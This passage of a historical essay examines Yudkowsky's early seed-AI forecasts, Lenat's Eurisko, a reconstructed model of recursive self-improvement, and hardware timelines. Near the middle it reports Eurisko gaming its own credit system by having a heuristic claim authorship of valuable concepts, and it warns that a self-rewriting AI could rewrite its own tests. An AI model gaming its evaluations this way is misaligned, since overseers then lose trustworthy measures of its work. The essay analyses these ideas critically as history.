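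AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to find examples of a new concept, and another was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. By combining and altering its concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce worse concepts, such as numbers that were both odd and even, and the share of its concepts that Lenat judged good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

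Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and not for arithmetic. When he added new ones by hand, the results improved slightly. He then decided to store heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so that a program called Eurisko could experiment on them too. Its rules for making a concept more general, more specific or more highly rated also applied to the rules themselves.

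Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game where players design fleets within a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Lenat gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts from the game and ran it at night on a computer in his office. It simulated about 10,000 battles and altered its designs after each one. Most players in the 1981 championship brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with large guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but Eurisko won again. Lenat withdrew after the organisers told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

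These victories were partly Lenat's work. Each morning he read the results, encouraged the conjectures that looked most useful and removed mistakes. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko's results in other fields were smaller. Johnson reported that it found a new layout for a memory cell on a chip, but Lenat noted that the most efficient way to build it was on the surface of a Möbius strip. When Lenat gave the program concepts about Lisp, the language he had written it in, it modified parts of itself to make them more efficient. This is the closest it came to a seed AI, but Johnson mentions no chain of further improvements.

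For decades, other researchers had little information about Eurisko beyond Lenat's publications. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later web post, quoted Yudkowsky's opinion that Eurisko might be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It also criticized Lenat's introductory paper for leaving programmers unable to tell what the program's main loop looked like.

Eurisko's source code turned up in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described searching an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis, and finding AM, Eurisko and files on Traveller. A password had protected Lenat's files until he died. Another enthusiast later ran Eurisko in a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat used, "with almost no changes". People can now study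 how the program worked, but they cannot determine from the code how much Lenat's morning selections contributed in 1981.

Eurisko is better evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that a program would stall than for his solution. In an encyclopaedia entry on Eurisko, Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox agree with him that the program's great limitation was in moving to new fields, because somebody had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for each one. Yudkowsky concluded that a program must understand architecture so that it can write such modules itself. But Lenat concluded that a program needs a very large store of ordinary knowledge, and spent the following decades building one, called Cyc.

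Hanson pressed this point on 10 September, writing that Lenat himself had learned from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big insights in AI, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong", and observed that Cyc had missed all its major goals. Cyc's failure is evidence against Lenat's approach, but it does not make Yudkowsky's approach more likely to work, because nobody had tried it.

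### Power, efficiency and intelligence

In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe the course of a seed AI. Power is the raw computing available to the AI. Efficiency is how much ability the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence is the ability that results.

Yudkowsky treated computing power as fixed in the short term. It would rise only over months, with Moore's Law, until the AI became intelligent enough to design better chips or help develop nanotechnology. Efficiency could rise much sooner, because a more intelligent AI would be better at rewriting its own code. Since intelligence depended on both power and efficiency, a gain in intelligence would raise efficiency, which would raise intelligence again on the same machine.

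The outcome depends on the size of these gains. If each gain is much smaller than the last, the total soon levels off and the AI stalls. Yudkowsky called the level at which each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going, the "Transcend Point". His "Singularity Point" comes later, when the AI also begins to increase its own power by improving hardware.

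Yudkowsky gave no formula for combining power and efficiency. The following reconstruction is not in his text, but it captures the argument in the simplest way, by multiplying them:

I = P × e(I)

I is intelligence, P is power, and e(I) is the efficiency that an AI of intelligence I can give its own program. Suppose that a programmer makes some improvement that raises the AI's intelligence by 1. The AI can now raise its efficiency by de/dI, the slope of efficiency against intelligence. On a machine of power P, this raises its intelligence by a further

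g = P × de/dI.

That gain leads to another of g × g, then g × g × g, and so on. If g stays the same and is less than 1, the initial gain and all the gains that follow add up to 1/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Power P | Slope de/dI | Gain per round g | Total from an initial gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No limit |
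| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

At g = 0.6, self-improvement turns an initial gain of 1 into a total gain of 2.5 and then stops. Doubling the machine's power with the same slope raises g to 1.2. The gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and the first ten add up to about 26. A program whose efficiency rises twice as steeply also takes g past the threshold of 1, without any new hardware. If the machine is twice as powerful but the program has half the slope, g stays at 0.6.

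Takeoff therefore begins when the product of power and slope reaches 1, and neither has a threshold of its own. Knowing only the trend in computer speed, or only the quality of the program, is not enough to predict the date. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in words. He thought the Transcend Point almost certainly required some minimum of power, and that raw power might affect the outcome as much as "all the complexities of architecture". He thought a vastly superhuman intelligence might write a program that could start a Singularity on a Mac Plus, an Apple home computer of the 1980s, but doubted that any human or seed AI could write one.

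The multiplication is an assumption, and it makes hardware look as effective as possible. If intelligence rose only with the square root of power, doubling the power would multiply g by about 1.4. An AI's g would then rise from 0.6 to 0.85, and an initial gain of 1 would grow to 6.6 and stop. The slope may also change as the AI becomes more intelligent, which would change g from round to round.

Yudkowsky's letters to Hanson later that month show that the reconstruction is close to what he meant. On 24 September, Hanson translated the argument into symbols for power, optimisation and intelligence, with a separate function for how fast the AI could improve each. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Fwd: AI big wins*, replied, "Exactly." He then wrote out a series in which the AI's first gain in intelligence determines the second, the two together determine the third, and so on. He held power and optimisation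 constant within each series. He imagined the AI raising its intelligence until it stalled, then optimising its code until that stalled, and alternating until neither worked. The reconstruction differs in merging the two kinds of improvement into one.

Yudkowsky gave Hanson the example of an AI that ran at 10¹³ operations a second, with code as well optimised as people could make it and the ability to design architectures. He thought it would improve itself until it could develop nanotechnology, without any increase in computing power. In 1996 he had put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second. Unless he had since lowered that estimate a great deal, he now expected takeoff on a machine with a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power. By the figure Bostrom used, the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 was less than three doublings short of 10¹³ operations a second.

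### Starting with too much power or too little

Nobody knew how efficient the first seed AI would be, and Yudkowsky worked through two possibilities in "Singularity Analysis". He compared human programmers with the "neural-level programmer", his term for the process by which genes cause the brain to wire itself.

If human programmers are much less efficient than that process, a crude and almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the brain. Twenty years later it might take up a tenth of the Internet and still run extremely slowly. But once such an AI passed the Transcend Point, it would have much room to improve. If it merely became as efficient as the brain's wiring, it could maintain its old level of intelligence with only 1 per cent of the power it was already using. Yudkowsky expected it to use the other 99 per cent to improve itself further, and to be capable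 of nanotechnology by the time it had used that up.

If human programmers are more efficient than the process that wires the brain, the seed AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It could perhaps have run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later. It would be only partially conscious by human standards, but the AI Advantage would make up the difference in overall ability. This AI would have no spare computing power to draw on. It might also be unable to write better code than its creators had, so its intelligence could stay at the human level for years.

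Clumsy programming therefore delays the AI but makes its takeoff more abrupt, and good programming does the reverse. The two estimates of the computing power the AI needs differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings. In an account based on hardware alone, this difference would only move the date, by 15 years if computing speed doubled every 18 months. In Yudkowsky's model, it also changes whether the AI quickly passes human ability or pauses at that level.

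He thought that such a plateau could last through "two or three additional doublings of power" but that the AI would eventually break through. He put the upper limit at ten years without explaining why. At 18 months per doubling, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. In the reconstruction, that is enough to raise g from 0.01 to 1 if the slope of efficiency does not change. An AI whose g was lower than 0.01, or whose slope fell as it gained power, would stay on the plateau longer. The ten-year limit also assumes that Moore's Law would continue, so the date when the AI leaves the plateau still depends on the hardware trend.

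Yudkowsky expected a stall followed by "a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". The rise would start below the human level, pass it quickly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

### Why a sudden rise?

Hanson asked why a breakthrough was plausible and not just one possibility among several. Yudkowsky replied that when something's rate of improvement depends on how good it already is, any reasonable formula gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or sustain themselves.

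This is not true in general. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own square root, it takes 8 units of time to rise from 1 to 25 and another 10 to reach 100. It never levels off, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The series in the reconstruction also has outcomes between a stall and an explosion. At g = 0.9 an initial gain of 1 grows to 10, and at g = 0.99 it grows to 100.

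The series doesn't determine the speed of takeoff either, because it gives the size of each round's gain but not how long the round takes. If each gain is 20 per cent larger than the last but takes twice as long to achieve, the gains grow without limit while the pace of improvement falls by 40 per cent with every round.

In a message of 27 September, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected any given version of a seed AI either to achieve everything it was capable of within a few hours or to get stuck on work that would take centuries. Between runs, the programmers would alter the AI. He argued that computers and brains differ so much in speed that the AI was unlikely to improve at exactly the human pace. This is a reasonable argument against an exact match, but a soft takeoff does not require one. If every factor of ten in duration between three hours and three centuries were equally likely, the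 AI would have about one chance in three of taking between a month and ten years.

Yudkowsky also argued that human progress looks smooth because researchers vary in ability: many are ordinary, a few are creative and an occasional one is a genius. He asked Hanson to imagine a world in which all physicists had the same ability. They would make no progress towards Newton's theory of gravity until they all became Newtons, and then none beyond what Newtons could achieve until they all became Einsteins. He thought a single AI would progress just as unevenly, with a burst of ideas at each new level of intelligence and then a levelling off, as in AM and Eurisko.

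Hanson drew the opposite lesson from history. He argued, in the 8 September exchange that Yudkowsky quoted, that people and their societies had been improving themselves for a very long time. They had tried the easy improvements first, and most growth had come from many small ones adding up across the whole economy. Yudkowsky replied that no natural system improves the thing that does the improving. Evolution shapes human brains, but human intelligence does not change how evolution works, whereas a seed AI would work directly on itself.

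That reply works for genes but less well for culture. As Hanson pointed out two days later, societies can choose what to teach their children, so they are fully self-enhancing. He also noted that the sudden changes in human history had been in the rate of growth, not the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that culture had not made human brains any smarter, so the loop was still incomplete. He was right about brains, but Hanson's examples remained the only evidence either of them had about long-run self-improvement, and they did not support a takeoff in weeks.

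### From understanding architecture to continued improvement

Much of Yudkowsky's forecast depends on the claim that an AI will keep improving once it understands its own architecture. With that understanding, the AI could add a module or reorganise the whole program, where before it could only make the existing program faster. Yudkowsky was right that speeding up a program has limits. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, "doesn't go to infinity" when it is run on itself. But a wider choice of changes does not determine how much each change will achieve, or how soon the good ones will run out.

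The people who write the first seed AI are an obvious test of the claim. They must understand its architecture, since they designed it, but they could not improve it quickly or they would already have done so. More made a similar point about cognitive scientists. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have the same understanding, plus a codic cortex and a computer's speed. That is a good reason to expect the AI to program faster than its creators and with fewer errors, but a weaker reason to expect it to have better ideas about what to program, especially if the codic cortex does not turn goals into designs.

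Hanson argued that an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself at any moment, and tries the most promising ones first. As it works through the list, it gets quicker at carrying out each idea, but the remaining ideas are harder and less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear, and agreed that it described an AI at a fixed level of intelligence. But he was concerned with the succession of levels, which he compared to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, more tries are unlikely to help, and somebody has to give the climber a boost.

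In another forwarded message, also headed *Fwd: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that each jump in intelligence must allow the AI to write a new list of ideas. If it cannot, the jump was too small and the AI has stalled. Continued improvement therefore depends on a condition that the AI must meet again at every level. Understanding architecture might meet it once or several times. If g is 1.2 for three rounds after the breakthrough and then falls to 0.5 because the best ideas are gone, an initial gain of 1 grows to about 7 and stops. The AI has then passed the Transcend Point, as Yudkowsky defined it, but has not gone "all the way".

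Eurisko had a different problem. Johnson described a run in which the program kept raising the value it assigned to one new heuristic, as if it were an important discovery. The heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for concepts with high values and entered its own name as their creator, so that it received the credit for them. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules, but it could no longer tell a better rule from one that only took credit for others. Yudkowsky's plan to test each module on speed, search depth and practice problems is a sensible defence, as long as the AI cannot change the tests. A seed AI that can rewrite any part of itself may also rewrite its tests, and a module can do better on its own test without making the whole AI better at designing modules.

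Yudkowsky admitted these doubts more openly on some days than on others. On 7 September he called it "just a guess" that architecture was the last obstacle, and on 8 September he told Hanson that he was guessing both that the key was adding new domains and that adding domains depended on architecture. Two days later he sent a list of projections with a line marking where the guesses began. The claims above the line were that the AI would stall at architectural design, that it would then proceed to human intelligence, and that human intelligence was easy to enhance. Only the sudden rise far beyond the human level and the fast hardware that would follow it were below the line. He had offered no new evidence in the meantime to explain why he no longer marked the claim about architecture as a guess.

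In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky made larger concessions to More than in any of the letters. He observed that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds of every kind get stuck at that level. Anyone guessing where AIs would suddenly halt "could do worse" than to guess the human level. His main counterargument was that human brains are limited by the genetic process that wires them, which has nothing like human intelligence and could hardly be expected to invent architectures. He also believed that giving a mental ability more neurons makes a person noticeably smarter at it, but admitted that this was hard to prove without further experiments.

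He then asked whether he could transcend human intelligence himself, using only the resources of his brain, if he were able to reprogram his own neurons. He had human intelligence and years of programming experience, and in the thought experiment he had complete access to his own program. He wrote, "I don't know." He was unsure whether he could free enough capacity for new abilities, or optimise anything at all, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first. An AI would have faster processors and could keep a copy of its earlier version, but his uncertainty about his own case shows that he did not regard understanding and access as sufficient.

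Yudkowsky repeated that More could be right. A measurement of how much further improvement a given improvement yields would have decided between them, but neither had one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the later paper in which he credited Good, Yudkowsky called this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified it as the key issue. He also agreed in that paper that researchers had made very little attempt to treat Good's thesis formally.

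## The Plan to Singularity, 1999 to mid-2000: hardware as one item in a schedule

In 1999 Yudkowsky moved from arguing about how a seed AI would behave to planning how people might build one. On 2 June Emlyn O'Regan, who had been reading "Coding a Transhuman AI", asked him on the mailing list whether he had started. Yudkowsky replied that he first had to ensure there was "an Internet capable of running it" and a community of programmers capable of writing it. He said he needed massive hardware, joined by a faster Internet and a system like distributed.net, which pooled the spare time of volunteers' computers. He also needed open-source volunteers and the will of the computing community.

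Yudkowsky was now worried that Moore's Law would fail for lack of customers. The hardware industry was "in serious jeopardy", he wrote, because ordinary software was ceasing to use all the speed that Intel could provide. If customers had no reason to buy faster chips, Intel would have no money to develop them.

His remedy was "scalable software", which becomes better, not just faster, with more computing power. His examples were Deep Blue and Eurisko. He thought Intel would stay in business only if word processors and accounting programs also became scalable, which would require a new way of writing them. He had begun designing a programming language for this purpose and hoped it would mature into one suitable for Elisson, his name for the seed AI.

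O'Regan also asked whether the AI would live in a simple simulated world or have to cope with full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky replied that AIs already had code, which was a richer sensory environment than any human had ever seen. An AI that works mainly on code doesn't need the computing power that Moravec's estimate allowed for sight. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion and still asked for a massive amount of hardware.

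Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, a message of 18 October, gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which he imagined the Internet supplying the computing power. On the eighth of each month, Planetary Computing Day, the world donates its spare computing power to a charity, and the Singularity Institute receives it in January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 8 January, the seed AI gets past whatever had been holding it back and begins to rewrite itself. At 10 it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement to make an assembler, a device that builds things with molecular precision. By 11 the assembler is reproducing throughout the atmosphere, there is new hardware under the basement, and the Internet is back to normal, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs.

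The timeline is playful, but it fits Yudkowsky's November definition of seed AI, in which self-improvement continues until it reaches either the limits of the hardware or nanotechnology. On Planetary Computing Day, it reaches nanotechnology within about two hours. The borrowed computers therefore have to be powerful enough for one morning's work, after which the AI makes its own computers.

### From a programming language to a seed AI

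Yudkowsky worked out the technical sequence in the *Plan* backwards, starting from the seed AI he had described in 1998 and looking for earlier technologies that would lead to it. On 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path to the Singularity. It ran from a new programming language to a self-optimizing compiler, then to a seed AI.

The language, Flare, would use XML, a general format for labelled data, for its programs, its data and eventually the state of a running program. Programmers could attach notes to any part of a program that other programs could read and use. Yudkowsky also wanted an open-source AI architecture, Aicore, made up of domain modules like those in "Coding". A company that wanted help with its cash flow would write a module for it, and Aicore would supply general skills such as prediction and planning.

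The first release, Aicore One, would not be able to learn new subjects by itself or alter its own architecture. Yudkowsky compared it to a picture of a mind, which later releases would turn into a sculpture and then into a mind.

Flare and Aicore together would make possible the self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. This one would also understand the program's logic. It could turn the processor's instructions back into readable code and rewrite a slow program to run fast on a particular machine. An AI with this ability could read and optimize every part of itself. In terms of his 1998 model, the compiler raises efficiency while power stays the same.

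Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough for a takeoff. Aicore Three, the last release before the seed AI, would learn to connect its own modules and improve some of its own code. He expected the result to be "a superbly optimized design", capable of coding tricks but not of scientific research. Elisson, the seed AI, would also need creativity.

Yudkowsky argued that a massive search through all possible designs could produce innovation in theory, so a self-modifying mind that understood search should be able to innovate in practice. But about 10³⁰¹ different programs are only 1,000 bits long, far too many for any computer to examine, so Elisson would have to know which designs to ignore. Yudkowsky needed to explain how it would know this, but the *Plan* gives no method. It refers readers to "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he expected to revise extensively before anyone built Elisson.

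Very little of the sequence existed in January 2000. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no final design, and he described Aicore One as "simply an idea".

### Why a mind would take so much design

Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would need "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He rejected the view that a few simple principles would be enough when combined with either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. The combination with knowledge is a fair description of Lenat's Cyc, though Yudkowsky named no project.

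Yudkowsky blamed the popularity of these views on the computers of the 1950s to the 1980s. Researchers had small projects and very weak machines, so they adopted theories of thought that promised success with those resources. Moravec had also blamed weak computers for AI's poor record, but he thought they had mainly prevented researchers from running good programs, which implies that faster machines would remove most of the difficulty. On Yudkowsky's account, researchers with faster machines would still have the wrong theories.

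Yudkowsky's history explains why researchers might have believed in simple principles, but they would have had the same reason to believe in them if the principles were correct, so it is not evidence that minds are complicated. Elsewhere in the *Plan* he went further and claimed, without giving an argument there, that any kind of thinking people can formalise mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

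Yudkowsky thought a mind would be a huge program, too large for any single project with realistic funding to write, so he planned an industry that would spread the work across many people. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, and he expected companies to pay for AI that made programming cheaper. Companies would write modules for their own purposes, volunteers would improve the shared architecture, and the seed AI project could use the results.

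This would supply much programming labour, but Yudkowsky did not think it was enough. He doubted that any team could turn the Aicore One concept into a working design without "Specialist-level assistance", because the concept would probably need further research and redesign. Elisson would need far more exceptional talent. An industry might attract such people and give them better tools, but it could also spend years on profitable modules that brought a seed AI no closer. Yudkowsky recognised this danger and wanted committed supporters of the Singularity among the project's leaders to keep it on course.

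### What the project still needed from hardware

The contents list in Yudkowsky's announcement of the *Plan* roughly shows how much attention he now paid to hardware. Four sections, on protecting the computer industry, parallel processing, scalable software and adaptive hardware, deal mainly with the supply or use of computing power. Together they take up 12 of the document's 403 kilobytes, compared with 16 for the section on software patents.

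The project still depended on hardware. Yudkowsky wrote in his opening section that its members had to make sure that computers able to run the seed AI existed and that they could get access to them. He repeated his June 1999 worry about demand for faster chips, adding that the cost of building a chip factory kept doubling along with the power of the chips, so manufacturers needed ever larger sales to pay for the next factory.

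Supercomputers depended on the same sales because, by 2000, many of them consisted of thousands of ordinary Pentium processors. Cheaper and faster desktop chips therefore made supercomputers cheaper and faster too. Yudkowsky wanted to encourage software that did something very useful with massive computing power, so that companies would build large machines and rent them out. An AI that helped people write software would create demand for chips, make programming cheaper and bring the project closer to an AI that could improve its own code.

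A group with a few part-time volunteers probably could not have had much effect on chip sales. Yudkowsky himself quoted Clemmensen's rule that the existing system was good enough to reach the Singularity and that modest changes to it would probably make little difference. If that was right, the project did not need to protect Moore's Law.

The *Plan* also proposes a way to get more out of each chip. Yudkowsky observed that a primitive processor needs thousands of transistors and a modern one millions, so a modern chip had room for a thousand primitive processors. Manufacturers didn't make such chips because programmers didn't know how to use them, but a self-optimizing compiler would adapt existing programs to them automatically. He expected this to lead to supercomputers with a billion processors instead of a million, which he thought should be more than enough to run a seed AI.

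That thousandfold increase is in the number of processors, not transistors. Each small processor would do less than a large one, and the design would be faster only for work that a program could divide into many parts. Yudkowsky wrote that the chips "would really help", but that the project did not rely on them. Companies would have to design and manufacture them, which would happen in "hardware time". He seems to have meant that this was slower than "Internet time", the rapid growth he wanted for the software.

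He had also given up on using the Internet for the final run, for political reasons. A program spread across the world's computers would attract public attention and give legislators an obvious target. Renting a supercomputer was more discreet. The October message shows he was still imagining the Internet scheme eleven weeks before he published the *Plan*. He mentions dropping it in the main text of three sections, whereas he marked the changes that followed the Institute's founding as separate notes. This suggests he dropped the scheme before January 2000, though he could have rewritten those sentences later.

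Computing power also affected the design. Yudkowsky intended the early versions of Aicore to take shortcuts, such as built-in knowledge the AI could not have learned for itself and parts it could not understand or change. Removing these shortcuts would make the program slower and larger, so he planned to remove them as computing became cheaper. He would leave some of this work until Elisson because the result might need a major supercomputer. Programmers on slow machines could therefore write useful AI, but not yet everything a seed AI required.

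### Three cases for the final run

In the section on "Transcendence", Yudkowsky described what would happen once Elisson showed signs of success. The AI might rewrite a large part of itself with much more creativity than before and show "flashes of smartness", but then be limited by the available computers. The project would then try to run it on adequate hardware, and he gave three possibilities.

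| Where adequate hardware is | What the project does |
|---|---|
| In the Singularity Institute's basement | Hardware is not a problem |
| Available to rent for a few days and "a couple of million bucks" | Quietly rents the best available machine and runs the latest version |
| Nowhere | Tries the best available machine, fails, continues its research, and tries again when a significantly better supercomputer appears |

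Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for the three cases and no estimate of the brain's computing power. He assumed for the rest of the section that the project would find adequate hardware.

The date of takeoff depends on when the programmers finish if adequate hardware already exists, and otherwise on computer manufacturers, much as it did for Moravec. The project's own research could also shorten the wait for hardware, because in the reconstruction of Yudkowsky's 1998 model, a program with a steeper slope of efficiency needs a less powerful machine.

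The project would also have to know why the AI had stopped improving. In 1998 Yudkowsky had described one stall caused by a failure to understand architecture and another caused by a lack of computing power. The two would look the same at first, but the programmers could test for the difference by running the same program on a faster machine. If it only reached the same level sooner, they would have reason to suspect the design. But this test might cost a couple of million dollars, and if the program failed on the best available machine, they would not know whether they needed a slightly better program or a much larger computer.

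Renting makes sense only if the takeoff is fast. If renting a supercomputer for four days costs $2 million, a year-long takeoff would cost about $180 million. The $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted for the project's first three years would pay for about 14 hours. He expected the AI to need the supercomputer only briefly because it would soon be able to develop nanotechnology. He guessed that developing it would take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He added that he was not an expert and could be "totally off base".

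In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky thought there was very little chance that the AI would stop at the human level, citing the curves of power, optimisation and intelligence in "Singularity Analysis". He had been less sure in that earlier paper, where he admitted that Max More could be right. The *Plan* added the argument that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so an AI that reached human intelligence should become a much better programmer and start to improve rapidly.

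Yudkowsky's comparison of Neanderthals and modern humans as programmers is not the "historical fact" he called it, because no Neanderthal ever had a computer to program. Modern humans also lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a program. Their skill at programming depends on mathematics, engineering and teaching as well as on their brains, and the comparison cannot separate these influences. If the AI did stop at the human level, Yudkowsky thought the project would probably have to announce it publicly and "hope for the best".

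### A seed AI for computers that did not exist

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. Nanotechnology would allow manufacturers to build far more powerful computers, which he called nanocomputers. He proposed that the project design a "brute-force" seed AI for these machines in advance, without being able to run it. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities.

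Yudkowsky reasoned from chess that a stupid seed AI might do the work of an intelligent one if its computer was fast enough. He believed Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second when it beat Kasparov, who considered about two, and speculated that the machine was therefore about one billionth as smart. He thought human evolutionary history made the approach worth trying, and called preparing such a program the single most effective strategy for dealing with early nanotechnology.

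A faster computer extends a search less when there are more options at each step. If a program has 10 options at each step, a billion times more computing power lets it look nine steps further ahead, because 10⁹ is a billion. With 1,000 options, it gains only three steps. A program that redesigns itself has many more options than a chess program, which has a few dozen legal moves and can recognise a win. It may also need a long series of tests to determine whether a change has helped.

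Yudkowsky thought that even the brute-force AI required some design as well as computing power. It would need "the ability to understand what needs improving", and its programmers would have to give it this ability without being able to test the whole program. They could run small parts on ordinary computers, but programs often fail when their parts first run together. Yudkowsky also expected creating any mind to be the hardest solvable intellectual task.

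Yudkowsky estimated that, if the design worked, the interval between nanotechnology and the Singularity would be the time needed to develop nanocomputers, or only slightly longer. The program would be ready before the hardware, so the date would again depend almost entirely on when sufficiently powerful computers arrived.

### A date from a race

Yudkowsky called his method of planning "navigation", meaning that he chose between possible futures rather than predicting one. The simplest version is to multiply the value of each future by its probability and compare the totals for different actions. In his example, one action leads to a war with nanotechnological weapons with a probability of 30 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Another lowers these probabilities to 20 and 45 per cent. The second action is better if preventing the war is worth more than half as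 much as gaining the Singularity, provided all the other futures are equally good. He admitted that he never did the arithmetic, and relied on rules of thumb drawn from it.

Yudkowsky used "CRNS time", short for Current Rate No Singularity, to find out which technologies were in a race. A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. For example, he estimated the date for AI by assuming that researchers would have no nanocomputers.

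| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, revised to 2010 or earlier |
| First adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| First people with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started his nanotechnology estimate from a 1995 *Wired* article in which Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the subject, predicted 2015. After adjusting for other experts' guesses and later developments, he gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015. He put the midpoint at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and announcements of large investments.

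Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would quickly lead to war and perhaps to human extinction. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made their use unlikely, but that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He believed a smarter-than-human AI could prevent the disaster, but that at the current rate of progress it would arrive ten years too late. He therefore set 2010 as the target for completing the project and said that 2005 would be better. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for reaching a Singularity before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely date for one.

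His probabilities show why he preferred 2005. If the chances outside each of his ranges are divided equally between early and late arrival, nanotechnology had a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving before 2002 and a 17.5 per cent chance before 2007. A project that finished in 2005 would have had more than an 80 per cent chance of finishing before nanotechnology arrived. A project that finished in 2010, the revised midpoint, would have had no better than an even chance.

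Uploading was too far away to win the race, because it would have to arrive thirty years early. AI had only ten years to make up, and Yudkowsky thought more investment could speed it up relatively easily. His schedule allowed about four years before Aicore had a substantial number of users, which left six before 2010. He thought the project could probably finish in that time if companies were rushing to invest in AI by then. The remaining work included the hardest stages, the self-optimizing compiler and Elisson, which he declined to schedule individually. The six years were therefore the time left before the deadline, not an estimate of how long those stages would take. He also warned that all his development times were "wild guesses".

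Hardware may still have influenced Yudkowsky's estimate that AI would arrive in 2020 at the current rate of progress. He did not explain how he chose that date. It is close to 2021, when his 1996 letter implied that computers would match the brain, and it falls at the start of the decade in which Moravec expected cheap machines to do so. Yudkowsky may have based it on such an estimate, or on a guess about how quickly researchers were learning to write AI. The target of 2005 to 2010 came from nanotechnology, but how much the project had to speed up AI also depended on the 2020 date.

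Meeting the target still required a sufficiently powerful computer, and Yudkowsky's earlier figures differ widely on when one would exist. By the figures in his 1996 letter, the largest computers of late 2010 would be about 650 times faster than those of 1996, but still about 150 times slower than the brain. A seed AI that needed as much computing power as a brain would therefore miss the deadline. But in 1998 he gave Hanson an estimate that a well-designed AI could take off at 10¹³ operations a second, which the same trend reaches in late 2001. If that estimate was right, the project could rent an adequate machine several years before its deadline.

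## The Singularity Institute's seed AI documents, mid-2000 to 2001

Sometime between the Singularity Institute's founding in July 2000 and 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky added a note to the *Plan* warning that much of it was obsolete. The Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open-source software, and he thought the AI industry he had wanted to create might be unnecessary. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages instead of following the long sequence from Flare and Aicore to Elisson.

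Yudkowsky explained that "improvements in the understanding of seed AI" might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for these improvements. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

Below the note, Yudkowsky left his original statement that a true mind is too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. He had changed his mind about this in less than sixteen months. In the note he mentioned neither faster computers nor a lower estimate of the computing power a mind needs. A better design would not have shortened a schedule based only on the hardware trend, so the note is the clearest sign in these documents that he now regarded the program as the main obstacle.

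Yudkowsky did not specify which improvements he meant. Version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" appeared four and a half months after the *Plan*, and he told the Foresight Institute's readers that he expected to extend it considerably. He could have been thinking of the May text or of later additions.

### Why the date moved to 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, asked Yudkowsky about his changing forecasts. Fehlinger remembered the date of the Singularity moving from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. He wanted to know whether Yudkowsky was expecting a software breakthrough with somewhat better computers or a major change in hardware.

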